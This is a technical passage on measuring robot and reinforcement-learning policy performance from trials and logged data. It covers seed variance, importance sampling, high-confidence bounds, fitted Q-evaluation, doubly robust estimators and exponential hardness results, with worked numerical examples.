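Independent trials can still come from the wrong distribution. The ice-pouring robot learned its task with a red cup on an otherwise empty table. It succeeded in 38 of 50 trials when the new objects in the scene were not red, but in only 4 of 50 when another red object was in view. If one deployment scene in five contained another red object, the success rate would be 0.8 × 0.76 + 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.62, but an evaluator who had tested only the first kind of scene would expect 0.76.

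An evaluator who knows the shares of the different kinds of scene can test each kind separately and weight the results by those shares, as in this calculation. Guessing which differences matter is harder. Arkhangelskiy found that one change in the relative positions of the camera and the bins shifted one policy's completion rate by 22 percentage points, more than the gap between the two leading policies. Intervals computed from these trials don't account for changes that happen after testing.

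### One trained policy and the method that trained it

Papers often use trials of one policy to claim that a training method is better, but those trials measure only that policy, and training involves chance too. The random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, determines things like the network's starting weights and the order of the data. A different seed gives a different policy, perhaps with a different success rate. A moderate change in training can also make a large difference on the robot. The two towel-folding policies, with 28 and 46 successes, came from different stages of one training run, and their prediction errors on held-out demonstrations differed by only about 16%.

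Suppose two equally good training methods each produce policies with an average success rate of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.10 across seeds. If a researcher trains one policy with each method and runs each policy 1,000 times, a standard test will find a significant difference about 78% of the time. The two policies do differ, but it would be wrong to conclude that one method is better. More trials make this error more likely because they make smaller differences between the two policies detectable.

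Splitting the trials among several policies trained from different seeds gives a more precise estimate of a method's average performance than running them all on one policy. With 100 trials in total, the standard error is 0.11 for one policy and 0.06 for five policies with 20 trials each. This requires four more training runs, which many researchers do not do. For example, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* notes that in The Colosseum, a benchmark with hundreds of test sets, each baseline method was trained with a single seed.

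An evaluator who has to approve one frozen policy doesn't need the extra seeds, and should spend all the trials on that policy.

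## Reweighting logged episodes to score a new policy

When real trials of a new policy would cost too much or put somebody at risk, the evaluator can use logged episodes from the policy already in use. If each episode has one decision, the evaluator can multiply each logged reward by the importance weight of its action, as in the gripping example. The same method works for episodes with many decisions, but the evaluator has to multiply the weights across steps, so the noise in the estimate can grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

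### The unknown dynamics cancel

Let b be the behaviour policy and π the target policy. Under π, an episode has probability d₁(s₁) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × … . Under b the expression is the same, except that b's action probabilities replace π's. The evaluator knows neither the starting distribution d₁ nor the transition probabilities P. But both appear in each expression, so they cancel when the evaluator divides one by the other. The importance weight of the episode is therefore

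w = [π(a₁ | s₁) / b(a₁ | s₁)] × … × [π(a_H | s_H) / b(a_H | s_H)].

Let p_π(τ) and p_b(τ) be the probabilities of an episode τ under the two policies, and G(τ) its return. The average of w × G over the episodes that b produces is

Σ p_b(τ) × [p_π(τ) / p_b(τ)] × G(τ) = Σ p_π(τ) G(τ) = J(π, M*).

Ordinary importance sampling estimates the policy's value as the average weighted return, Ĵ_IS = (1/n) × Σᵢ wᵢGᵢ. It is unbiased at any sample size if b gives some probability to every action π might take. In *Bounds on sample size for policy evaluation in Markov environments*, Peshkin and Mukherjee prove that the cancellation also works when the agent sees only part of the state, as long as both policies act on the recorded observations.

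The cancellation requires d₁ and P to be the same in deployment as during logging, so the estimate does not account for changes in either since then.

### Longer episodes

Suppose the log holds 1,000 episodes in which the behaviour policy chose between two actions by a fair coin toss at every step. The target policy is deterministic, and its returns are 0 or 1 with a mean of 0.5. A logged episode counts only if every action matches the one the target policy would have taken. In an episode of H steps, this happens with probability 1/2^H, and the episode then has weight 2^H. By Peshkin and Mukherjee's variance formula, the weighted return of one episode has variance 2^H × 0.5 − 0.25.

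| Steps | Weight of a matching episode | Expected matches in 1,000 episodes | Standard error | Logged episodes needed to equal 1,000 real trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 500 | 0.027 | 3,000 |
| 3 | 8 | 125 | 0.061 | 15,000 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 0.13 | 63,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 | 0.72 | 2 million |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.001 | 23 | 2.1 billion |

A thousand real trials of the target policy would give a standard error of 0.016. At ten steps the importance-sampling estimate is still unbiased, but no log of 1,000 episodes can give an estimate near 0.5. In 61% of logs, no successful episode matches the target policy's actions, and the estimate is 0. In the rest, the estimate is at least 1,024/1,000, or about 1.02, which is higher than the maximum possible value of any policy.

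A few episodes can dominate the estimate even when the two policies are fairly similar. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for when the ratios at different steps are independent and follow the same distribution. The average squared weight of an episode is the average squared ratio of one step, raised to the power H, the number of steps. The average weight is always 1, so a large average square means that a few episodes carry most of the weight. Suppose the logged policy chose between two actions by tossing a fair coin, and the target policy picks the first action 60% of the time. The ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, and their average square is 1.04. The average squared weight is about 1.5 after 10 steps and about 50 after 100.

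A difference between the policies can also reduce the noise. Suppose the target policy takes a certain action in 1% of episodes, and only that action earns a reward of 1. A thousand trials of the target policy contain about ten successes, and the standard error of the average reward is 0.003. If the behaviour policy takes the action half the time, each success has a weight of 0.02, and the standard error from a thousand episodes falls to 0.0003. In *Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation Through Behavior Policy Search*, Hanna, Thomas and colleagues (2017) developed a method that uses this effect by adjusting the behaviour policy during data collection. The method cannot improve existing logs, and the researchers note that importance sampling on such logs often has a much higher variance than real trials of the target policy.

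### Two ways to reduce the noise

Ordinary importance sampling multiplies every reward by the weight of the whole episode, including the ratios for actions taken after the reward arrived. Those actions cannot have affected the reward, and their ratios average 1, so they add only noise. Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, proposed weighting each reward by the ratios up to its own step:

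Ĵ_PD = (1/n) × Σᵢ Σₜ (product of the first t ratios in episode i) × rᵢₜ.

This per-decision version is also unbiased. Suppose that each step in the ten-step example gives a reward of 0.1 with probability one half, whatever the agent does. With 1,000 episodes, the per-decision version reduces the standard error from 0.53 to 0.14. If the whole reward comes at the last step, as in the cup task, the two estimators are identical.

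The other version is the many-step form of the estimator that divides by the sum of the weights, called weighted or self-normalised importance sampling:

Ĵ_WIS = Σᵢ wᵢGᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ.

In the three-step example, this estimate is the success rate among the 125 or so matching episodes, and its standard error is about 0.045 instead of 0.061. At ten steps, the estimate usually depends on one or two episodes. In 38% of logs, no episode matches and the formula gives 0/0.

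Self-normalising biases the estimate towards the behaviour policy's value. If the log contains a single episode, its weight cancels, and the estimate is that episode's return, whichever policy is being scored. Suppose a one-step task has two actions, A, which always returns 1, and B, which always returns 0. The behaviour policy picks A half the time and the target policy picks it 90% of the time, so the target policy's true value is 0.90. Over many logs of ten episodes, the self-normalised estimate averages 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.08. The ordinary estimate averages exactly 0.90, but its standard deviation is 0.28. The self-normalised estimate is biased, but the bias shrinks to zero as the log grows. Precup and colleagues also give a self-normalised form of the per-decision estimator, which has the same two properties.

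The effective sample size measures how much information the weights leave:

ESS = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ².

The effective sample size equals n, the number of logged episodes, when all the weights are equal and is close to 1 when one weight dominates. In the coin-toss example, it is the number of matching episodes, which is about 125 at three steps and about one at ten. In a large log, it is roughly n divided by the average squared weight. For the policy that picks the first action 60% of the time, 1,000 episodes of 100 steps therefore have an effective sample size of about 20.

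An estimate can be bad even when the effective sample size is large. In a log of 1,000 rim grips, half the records have a weight of 1 and half have a weight of 0. The effective sample size is 500, yet the ordinary estimate is 0.30, far below the true value of 0.75. The average weight is a better check here, because it should be near 1 but is 0.5.

### A valid lower bound with heavy-tailed weights

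Before replacing a working policy, an evaluator usually wants a lower bound on the new policy's value. Hoeffding's inequality gives one, but its margin is proportional to the range of possible weighted returns, and a weighted return can be as large as the largest possible weight. In the ten-step example, the 95% lower bound from 1,000 episodes is about 40 below the estimate, even though the value must lie between 0 and 1.

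*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) compares several lower bounds on a new policy's expected return in a simplified version of mountain car, a standard test in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. It uses 100,000 logged episodes of at most 20 steps. The weighted returns averaged 0.191. The largest observed was about 316, but the largest possible was over a billion. The table gives the 95% lower bounds.

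| Method | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein inequality | −129,703 |
| Anderson's inequality | 0.055 |
| Truncation | 0.154 |

The empirical Bernstein inequality uses the observed variance and divides the range by n instead of √n, but a range of a billion divided by 100,000 episodes is still 10,000. Anderson's inequality depends on the largest observed value instead of the largest possible one, but it requires all the episodes to come from a single behaviour policy, and many logs combine several.

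Thomas and colleagues' own method replaces every weighted return Xᵢ above a threshold c with c. This can only lower the average, so a valid lower bound on the truncated average is also a valid lower bound on the policy's value. The truncated returns Yᵢ = min(Xᵢ, c) lie between 0 and c, so the empirical Bernstein inequality now gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π, M*) ≥ Ȳ − √(2V ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

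where Ȳ is the average of the Yᵢ and V their sample variance. This is a finite-sample guarantee. It requires independent episodes, returns that are never negative, and a threshold chosen without the episodes in the formula. Thomas and colleagues use a twentieth of the data to choose c and the rest to compute the bound. A low threshold throws away genuine returns, while a high one inflates the last term. For mountain car the best value was around 100.

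In the three-step coin-toss example, a typical log of 1,000 episodes gives a lower bound of about 0.26 on the true value of 0.5. At ten steps, 1,000 episodes don't give a bound above zero at any threshold, and 100,000 episodes give a bound of about 0.21.

Thomas and colleagues also tested the method on web advertising, in a simulator fitted to data from a large company's site. At each of 20 steps, the policy chose between two classes of advertisement and earned a reward of 1 for a click. The old policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per episode and the new one 0.086. Two million logged episodes gave a 95% lower bound of 0.077, barely above the old policy's value, and five million gave 0.0803. They then ran the new policy for a million episodes, which raised the bound to 0.081 (the paper prints 0.81, evidently a misprint). If clicks are roughly independent, about 5,500 episodes of the new policy would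 usually be enough for a standard statistical test to show that it was better than 0.0765. Logged data make sense here because the site had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day and a bad policy would have been expensive. According to *Bootstrapping with Models*, this kind of bound needs too much data for robots, which produce far fewer episodes.

### The bound as a safety test

In a second paper, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, use the bound to decide whether a new policy may replace the old one:

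1. Put a fifth of the logged episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Search the training set for one candidate policy, favouring those predicted to pass the test.
3. Compute a lower bound on the candidate's value from the test set.
4. Deploy the candidate if the bound is at least as high as the old policy's value. Otherwise keep the old policy.

Only one candidate goes through the test, so the search does not raise the risk of accepting a bad policy.

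With few episodes, the search tended to find candidates that looked excellent on the training set but failed the test. Thomas and colleagues reduced this problem by allowing only mixtures of the old policy and a new one, with the proportions set by cross-validation. On mountain car, the truncated bound could approve an improvement after 900 episodes, or 400 with mixtures. A bootstrap interval needed as few as 50, but it has no finite-sample guarantee. The test wrongly approved a policy less than 0.6% of the time, well below the permitted 5%. These experiments needed far less data than the advertising test of a fixed policy, probably in part because the search could pick a policy that the log supported.

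The 5% risk applies to each test. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* states that the risk of at least one bad approval over k rounds is at most twice the risk of a single round. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrects this to k times the risk of a single round. With a 5% risk per round, the upper bound over ten rounds is therefore 50%, not 10%.

### Weighting states instead of episodes

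A policy's value depends on how often it visits each state, what it does there and what reward follows. The order of the earlier actions matters only through the state they lead to. An evaluator can therefore give each logged step its own weight:

(target policy's share of visits to s / log's share of visits to s) × π(a | s) / b(a | s).

This approach, called marginalised importance sampling, removes the product over the steps of the episode. The left-hand factor is the state density ratio, and the whole product is the occupancy ratio.

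*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the gain with states arranged in a circle. Suppose the behaviour policy moves clockwise 80% of the time and the target policy moves anticlockwise 80% of the time. The action ratio is 0.25 for a clockwise step and 4 for an anticlockwise one, and its average square is 3.25. An episode's weight is the product of these ratios, so over ten steps its average square is about 131,000. But by symmetry both policies visit every state equally often in the long run, so the density ratio is 1 everywhere. Each step's weight is then its action ratio, whose average square stays at 3.25 however long the episode lasts.

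The evaluator generally has to estimate the density ratio and, when there are few states, can do this one step at a time. Both policies start with the same share of episodes in each state. For each state, the evaluator reweights the logged transitions by their action ratios to estimate the target policy's probability of moving to each next state. Multiplying these probabilities by the current shares and summing over the current states gives the target policy's shares at the next step.

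Suppose the ten-step coin-toss task has two states, on track and off track. An episode is equally likely to start in either, and the target policy's action keeps the state unchanged with probability 0.8. The return is 1 if the episode ends on track and 0 otherwise, so the policy's value is 0.5. If the log visits both states equally often, then at every step about 250 episodes in each state contain the target policy's action. Estimating the transition probabilities from those records gives a standard error of about 0.022, compared with 0.72 for weighting whole episodes. At 100 steps it would still be 0.022. *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (2019) shows that, for this kind of estimator, each step adds a term to the variance instead of multiplying it.

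State weights help because different episodes pass through the same states. If every sequence of actions leads to a different state, the state weight equals the weight of the whole history, and the exponential growth returns. The same happens if the evaluator treats the entire history as the state to restore the Markov property. If the log omits part of the state, such as how slippery the cup is, two records that look identical may lead to different outcomes, and the state weights can be wrong, whereas weighting whole episodes does not require a complete state.

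With many states, the evaluator has to fit the ratio with a function such as a neural network. Liu and colleagues use the fact that, when the weights are correct, the weighted flow into each state equals the weighted flow out of it. They choose the weights that minimize the largest imbalance over a family of test functions. If the family includes the target policy's true value function, a small imbalance guarantees a small error in the estimated value. Wrong weights can show no imbalance when the family is too limited.

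### Fitted occupancy ratios

van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, replace this search against test functions with a series of ordinary fitting problems. Their method, FORE, estimates the occupancy ratio for tasks with a discount factor γ, the chance that the episode continues for another step:

1. Give every logged state–action pair a weight of 1.
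2. For each record, draw the action that the target policy would take in the next state.
3. Build a pool in which a share 1 − γ consists of starting states with the target policy's actions, and a share γ consists of the next state–action pairs from step 2, weighted by the current weights.
4. Fit a function that estimates how much more common each state–action pair is in the pool than in the log. Its values become the new weights.
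5. Repeat steps 3 and 4.

This procedure leaves only the true occupancy ratio unchanged. The error in the weights is measured by relative entropy, which describes how far apart two distributions are. With unlimited data and a function family that includes the true ratio, each repetition multiplies the remaining error by at most γ. The guarantee for finite data has a slower rate of (1 + γ)/2. With γ = 0.99 and 10,000 records, about 1,840 repetitions are enough to make the error from the starting weights negligible.

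Earlier guarantees also required either a sufficiently rich family of test functions or a fitted family that contains the result of every intermediate update. FORE needs neither, but the logged data must cover everything the target policy does. The statistical error in the policy's value grows in proportion to the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), apart from logarithmic factors. The bound also contains a constant that grows with a power of e^(2R), where R limits how far the logarithm of any fitted weight may be from its average. If the data cover some states thinly, the weights there have to be large, so R has to be large and the bound becomes very loose, even though the weights no longer multiply along the episode.

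A fitted ratio is also hard to check because, unlike rewards, the correct weights are not recorded in the data. There is therefore no standard held-out score for choosing the function family or deciding when to stop fitting. van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, offer a partial remedy. They assume that a fitted ratio may rank state–action pairs correctly even if its sizes are wrong, and adjust the sizes while keeping the order, so the method cannot correct ranking errors. After the adjustment, pairs with the same weight should, on average, keep that weight when the update in steps 3 and 4 is applied to them. They prove that the result is nearly as accurate as the best possible correction that preserves the order.

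### Unknown or zero behaviour probabilities

Precup and colleagues point out that the action probabilities of complex agents may be unavailable, and a doctor or human operator has none to record. If the probabilities are estimated instead, small errors compound over many steps. Suppose the behaviour policy took the target policy's action with probability 0.5 at every step, but the estimate is 0.45. Each ratio is then 11% too large, and the weight of a ten-step episode is 2.9 times too large. More episodes reduce this error only if they improve the estimated probabilities.

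Self-normalising cancels an error that is the same in every episode, but not errors that vary between states. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) used estimated behaviour probabilities in four settings based on the simulated robot benchmark MetaWorld. Mean squared error ranged from 5.8 to 281 with unnormalised weights and from 0.004 to 0.24 with normalised ones. The experiment does not show how much of the difference came from badly estimated probabilities and how much from the usual variation of the weights.

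FORE avoids the problem because it uses only the logged transitions and the target policy's actions. It still assumes that the recorded states include everything that influenced both the logged actions and the outcomes.

Suppose instead that the behaviour policy never takes some action that the target policy would take. Thomas and colleagues prove that if returns cannot be negative, ordinary importance sampling is too low on average, because the episodes missing from the log count as zero. Their truncated lower bound is still valid, though it may be far below the true value. The self-normalised estimate can be too high, because it treats the covered episodes as representative of the rest.

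Small gaps in the log's coverage add up over a long episode. If the target policy has a 1% chance of taking an unlogged action at each step, 63% of its 100-step episodes contain at least one. The log can still represent the other 37%, so Chen and colleagues go too far in stating that a gap at a single step makes the logged and target distributions of episodes mutually singular, meaning they have no episodes in common.

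When logs have gaps, an evaluator can report a range instead of a single number. Van der Laan and Kallus modify FORE to estimate only the covered reward, which the target policy collects before its first uncovered action. They also estimate m, the share of the policy's discounted visits that come before that action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and values are scaled to the same range, the policy's value lies between the covered reward and the covered reward plus 1 − m. For the rim-grip log, the covered reward is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and m is 0.5, which gives the range of 0.30 to 0.80 found earlier. In a long task with γ = 0.99 and a 1% chance of an uncovered action at each step, m is also about 0.5, so the range covers about half the scale even with unlimited data.

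## Estimating from logs with learned value functions

Importance weights correct for the actions that the behaviour policy took. An evaluator can instead use the log to learn how much reward the evaluated policy would collect after each state and action, and take the prediction for the starting states as the policy's value. This method needs no behaviour probabilities and avoids the long products that make episode weights noisy. But the learned predictions may have errors that more data does not correct.

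### Fitted Q-evaluation

The Q-function, Q_h(s, a), is the expected total reward from step h to the end of the episode if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the target policy π from then on. Averaging it over the target policy's actions gives the value of the state, V_h(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Q_h(s, a). The Bellman equation links each step to the next:

Q_h(s, a) = E[r + V_{h+1}(s′)].

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) solves this equation backwards by regression. Duan and Wang (2020), in *Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation*, analyse the following procedure:

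1. Set the predicted value after the last step to zero.
2. For every logged record (s, a, r, s′), compute the target y = r + V̂_{h+1}(s′), starting with the last step, h = H.
3. Fit a function Q̂_h that predicts y from s and a. It can be a table of averages, a linear function or a neural network.
4. Go back one step and repeat, until Q̂₁ is ready.
5. Average Q̂₁ over the starting states and the target policy's actions.

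Suppose the cup task has two steps. The arm grips the cup by the handle or the rim, and the grip turns out firm or loose. The arm then carries the cup slowly or fast. The behaviour policy chose each action by a coin toss, and the target policy always grips the handle and carries slowly. In a log of 200 episodes, 80 of the 100 handle grips were firm and the other 20 were loose. Slow carries succeeded 54 times out of 60 with a firm grip and 20 times out of 40 with a loose one.

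FQE starts with the carry, where the predicted value of carrying slowly is 54/60 = 0.90 for a firm cup and 20/40 = 0.50 for a loose one. It then goes back a step and assigns each of the 100 handle grips a target of 0.90 or 0.50, depending on whether the grip left the cup firm or loose. The average of these targets is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.82, which is the estimated value of the policy.

If these are the true rates, FQE has a standard error of about 0.038, compared with 0.114 for ordinary importance sampling and 0.054 for the self-normalised version. The importance sampling errors are larger because both versions use only the 50 or so episodes in which both actions match. FQE uses every handle grip and every slow carry, including those from episodes in which only one action matches.

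Duan and Wang prove that FQE with linear functions gives the same estimate as fitting a linear model of the dynamics and evaluating the policy in it. With a table of states, it also matches one of the state-weighting methods from the previous section. FQE is therefore a kind of model-based evaluation and has the same weakness. If the regression ignores how firmly the arm holds the cup, it predicts 74/100 = 0.74 for every slow carry, so FQE estimates the policy's value as 0.74. More episodes from the same behaviour policy would not correct this estimate.

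### Using weights to correct the value function

Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the one-step doubly robust estimator to many steps. For each logged episode, the evaluator starts at the last step and works backwards:

D_t = V̂(s_t) + ρ_t × [r_t + γD_{t+1} − Q̂(s_t, a_t)], with D_{H+1} = 0.

Here ρ_t is the importance ratio for a single step, and γ is 1 for tasks like the cup task. The estimate is the average of D₁ over the episodes.

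An error in Q̂ does not bias the estimate, because the two terms containing Q̂ cancel when averaged over the behaviour policy's actions. The average of ρ_t × Q̂(s_t, a_t) is Σₐ π(a | s_t) Q̂(s_t, a), which equals V̂(s_t). This leaves ρ_t × [r_t + γD_{t+1}], the recursive form of per-decision importance sampling. The terms cancel only if the ratios are correct and Q̂ was fitted to other episodes.

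The error shows up in the variance instead. Let Δ = Q̂ − Q be the error of the value function. Jiang and Li prove that, given the earlier steps, the variance of D_t is

Var[V(s_t)] + E[Var(ρ_t Δ(s_t, a_t) | s_t)] + E[ρ_t² Var(r_t)] + γ² E[ρ_t² Var(D_{t+1})].

Only the second term contains Δ directly, though errors at later steps enter through the last term. The table shows the formula applied to the 200 cup episodes.

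| Value function | Its own estimate | Doubly robust estimate, on average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.052 |
| Ignores how firmly the arm holds the cup | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.055 |
| Predicts 0 everywhere | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.114 |

For the middle row, the correction comes from the 50 episodes in which both actions match. Of these, 41 succeeded, and the value function predicted 37. The difference of 4, multiplied by the weight of 4 and divided by 200, adds 0.08 to 0.74.

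If the ratios are wrong, the cancellation is only partial. Suppose the evaluator believes the behaviour policy took each matching action with probability 0.45 instead of 0.5. Importance sampling then gives 1.01, which is impossible for a success rate. The doubly robust estimate with the flawed value function is 0.84.

Even with a perfect value function, the estimate is still noisy for long episodes, because the last two terms multiply the variance of rewards and later steps by ρ². In the earlier ten-step coin-toss example, with 1,000 episodes and success decided by chance at the last step, a perfect Q̂ lowers the standard error only from 0.72 to 0.51. Jiang and Li show that when the state is the whole history, no unbiased estimator can do better. FQE avoids this limit by assuming that different episodes pass through the same states.

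Jiang and Li also describe a compromise estimator for tasks whose dynamics are well understood but whose rewards are not. The estimator subtracts the predicted value of the state that came next, which removes much of the noise caused by random transitions. This introduces a bias of at most ε × V_max × (γ + … + γ^H), where ε is the largest error in the transition probabilities and V_max is the largest predicted value. With ε = 0.01, ten steps and values up to 1, the bias is at most 0.10.

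### How fast the error shrinks

Guarantees for FQE usually assume completeness, which means that the family of functions the regression can fit contains the reward function and, for every function in the family, that function's expected value at the next step under the target policy. A table with one entry for every state and action always satisfies this. A family of functions that ignore how firmly the arm holds the cup does not, because the reward depends on the grip.

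For a table, Duan and Wang prove that if the number of logged steps N is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ

|estimate − value| ≤ 3H² × √(1 + χ²) × √(ln(12/δ) / (2N)) + a term that shrinks as 1/N.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step. The coverage term, 1 + χ², is the average squared ratio between the target policy's share of visits to a state–action pair and the log's share. The target policy's early steps count more heavily toward its share. The term equals 1 when the two shares are the same for every pair.

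The error shrinks with the square root of N, the usual statistical rate, and grows only as a power of the horizon H. As a share of the maximum return, it grows with √(H/K), where K is the number of episodes. If coverage stays the same, doubling the horizon therefore doubles the number of episodes needed for the same relative error. With episode weights, going from 10 to 20 steps in the coin-toss example multiplied the number of episodes needed by about 1,000.

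The constants make the bound loose. With ten steps, 1,000 episodes, a coverage term of 2 and δ = 0.05, the leading term is 7.0, while the return cannot exceed 10. Duan and Wang also prove a lower bound of nearly the same form. For any estimator, there is an environment almost indistinguishable from the real one in which the error exceeds this lower bound with probability at least one sixth, so no other estimator can have a much better rate.

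### What data coverage measures

For linear functions, the rate is the same but the coverage term changes. It becomes the largest value, over all functions f in the family, of

(average of f under the target policy)² / (average of f² in the log).

The log therefore only has to be informative about differences that the function family can express. *Off-Policy Fitted Q-Evaluation with Differentiable Function Approximators* (2022) extends this kind of term to neural networks. It points out that for two normal distributions with the same variance and different means, the ratio of their densities has no upper limit, but the χ² term is finite.

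Suppose the logged grip forces are centred on 4 newtons and the target policy's on 7, both with a standard deviation of 1. The average squared ratio is e⁹, or about 8,100. If the value is a linear function of the force, the coverage term is 1 + 3² = 10, and the error bound is about 28 times smaller. This gain depends on the value really being linear, which it was not in the earlier example of the cracked cup.

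Other analyses define coverage differently, and *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) aims to connect the definitions. It assumes only realisability, meaning that the true Q-function is linear in the chosen features. This assumption is much weaker than completeness, and under it FQE can fail even with perfect data.

Suppose state X gives a reward of 0.8 and leads to state Y, which gives −0.2 at every step forever. With γ = 0.9, Y is worth −2 and X is worth 0.8 − 1.8 = −1. The only feature is 1 for X and 2 for Y, so the predicted values are θ and 2θ, and θ = −1 gives the correct value for both states. The log contains only moves from X to Y. In a task without a fixed end, FQE repeats the same regression until the predictions settle. Here each round replaces θ with 0.8 + 1.8θ, so starting from 0, θ becomes 0.8, 2.24, 4.83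 and so on without limit.

Amortila and colleagues study LSTDQ, a method that looks directly for the θ that the update leaves unchanged. Solving θ = 0.8 + 1.8θ gives −1. They define the coverage term for this method in three steps:

1. Find B, the best linear prediction of the next step's features under the target policy from the current features.
2. Start from the average features of the starting states, apply B repeatedly, and take the discounted average of the results, μ.
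3. Compute C = μᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ, where Σ is the average of φφᵀ over the log and φ is the vector of features.

When B is too large for the discounted average to exist, as in the example of X and Y, they use an equivalent formula without it. They prove that with enough data, the error is at most a constant times

V_max / (1 − γ) × √(C × ln(1/δ) / n),

where n is the number of logged transitions and V_max the largest possible return.

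With a table of states, C is the average squared occupancy ratio. If the evaluator groups similar states, C is the average squared ratio for the groups. Under completeness, B predicts the next features exactly, and C becomes the standard linear coverage term, like the 10 in the grip-force example. Unlike C, an older candidate based on how close the LSTDQ equations are to having no unique solution changes when the features are rescaled.

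The theorem shows which logs are informative, but an evaluator cannot compute an interval directly from it because it leaves the constant unspecified. How much data is enough can also depend on how close the equations are to having no unique solution. A second version of the bound avoids this by computing C from the log, but it adds a factor for the number of features.

### Problems that no estimator can solve

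Even with realisability and good coverage of the features, estimating a policy's value accurately can take a number of records exponential in the horizon H. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) assumes that every policy's Q-function is exactly linear in d features and that the log covers all directions of the feature space as evenly as possible. It proves that any estimator may still need on the order of (d/2)^H records to get within a constant error of the value.

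With d = 8, the construction has four ordinary states and one special state at each step. The log contains only ordinary states. The first action leads from any ordinary state to the next step's special state. The features force a linear value function to give the special state twice the average value of the first action in the ordinary states. Each step back therefore doubles the special state's value and any error in it.

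The policy starts in the special state. At the last step, each ordinary state gives a reward of +1 or −1 with an average of r₀, so the policy's value is r₀ × 2^H. With H = 20 steps, the value is 0 if r₀ is 0 and 1 if r₀ is about one in a million. The log differs between the two cases only in those last rewards, and telling the cases apart takes roughly a trillion records.

The log does not cover the special state, and an evaluator using a table of states would immediately see that data are missing. Wang, Foster and Kakade show that linear features do not make up for the missing data, even though the features seem to connect the special state to the logged ones.

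They also give two conditions that prevent the explosion. One is completeness, which fails here because the features can represent the true values but not the results of updating slightly wrong ones. The other is a small shift between the log and the target policy. Their bound on the squared error multiplies together one factor per step, each measuring how far the target policy's next features go beyond the logged ones. Over 20 steps, a factor of 1.1 grows to 6.7 and a factor of 2 to about a million.

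*Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (Jajoo, September 2026) proved a similar result for a log that visits every hidden state often. In the paper's example, the agent moves along one of two lanes that look identical. At the end it earns a reward of 1 with probability 1/4 in one lane and 3/4 in the other. The target policy always continues straight, but the evaluator does not know which lane the policy's first move leads to. Its value is therefore either 0.25 or 0.75.

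The behaviour policy sometimes goes through gates that put the agent in a known lane. An episode with a gate contains no information about where the first move would have led, so only episodes that continue at every step help. These make up (1/3) × (2/3)^(H−2) of episodes with H steps, or about one in 22,000 when H = 24.

This log passes several standard checks. The behaviour policy takes every action with probability at least 1/6, and from the second step on the agent is in each lane at least a third of the time. The behaviour policy tends to repeat its latest gate, so its later actions help predict the current lane, but we cannot use them to determine the lane that the first move would have led to.

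Jajoo calculated how many logged episodes the best possible estimator needs to get within 1/8 of the target policy's value in 90% of attempts. It needs 43 when episodes last 4 steps, 1,110 when they last 12 and 143,982 when they last 24, even though the evaluator knows both candidate environments completely. Simulations matched these predictions. Seven fresh episodes from the target policy are enough at any episode length.

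The theorem covers logs whose behaviour policy depends on the history, in tasks where the agent cannot see the full state. It does not apply if later records reveal the hidden state after each history, rather than only on average over histories. The example is a worst case, but a doctor who tends to continue an earlier treatment also follows a policy that depends on the history.

### Intervals around a learned estimate

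An interval can describe either the policy's value, which is its mean return, or the return of a single future episode. Suppose a dosing policy's returns are normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. After 10,000 real episodes, the 95% interval for the mean is about ± 0.2, but 95% of individual patients' returns still fall within about ± 20 of the mean. A hospital choosing between two policies mainly needs the mean, while a patient may care more about the range of individual returns.

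| Method | What it covers | Valid at finite samples? | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality on doubly robust estimates | Mean return | Yes | Known action probabilities |
| Computable bound for linear FQE | Mean return | Yes | Completeness |
| Bootstrap over episodes | Mean return | No, only as the log grows | Completeness; data coverage |
| Model-based bootstrap | Mean return | No, only as the log grows | A table of states; data coverage |
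| Minimax value interval | Mean return | Not as used in practice | A correct family of Q-functions or of occupancy ratios |
| Conformal prediction with exact weights | One episode's return | Yes | Known action probabilities |
| Conformal prediction with estimated weights | One episode's return | No, approximate | Accurate weights and return model |

**Finite-sample bounds.** The doubly robust estimates from each episode are independent and unbiased, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. In the cup example with the flawed value function, single-episode estimates range from −2.22 to 1.78, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% interval of ± 0.38. The usual normal approximation gives ± 0.11. Jiang and Li used the approximation in their experiments because strict intervals are usually too pessimistic.

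Duan and Wang give a bound for linear FQE that the evaluator can compute from the log. It is valid even if the behaviour policy changed during logging in response to earlier results. But for 1,000 ten-step episodes spread evenly over two states and two actions, the bound is about ±89, even though the return cannot exceed 10.

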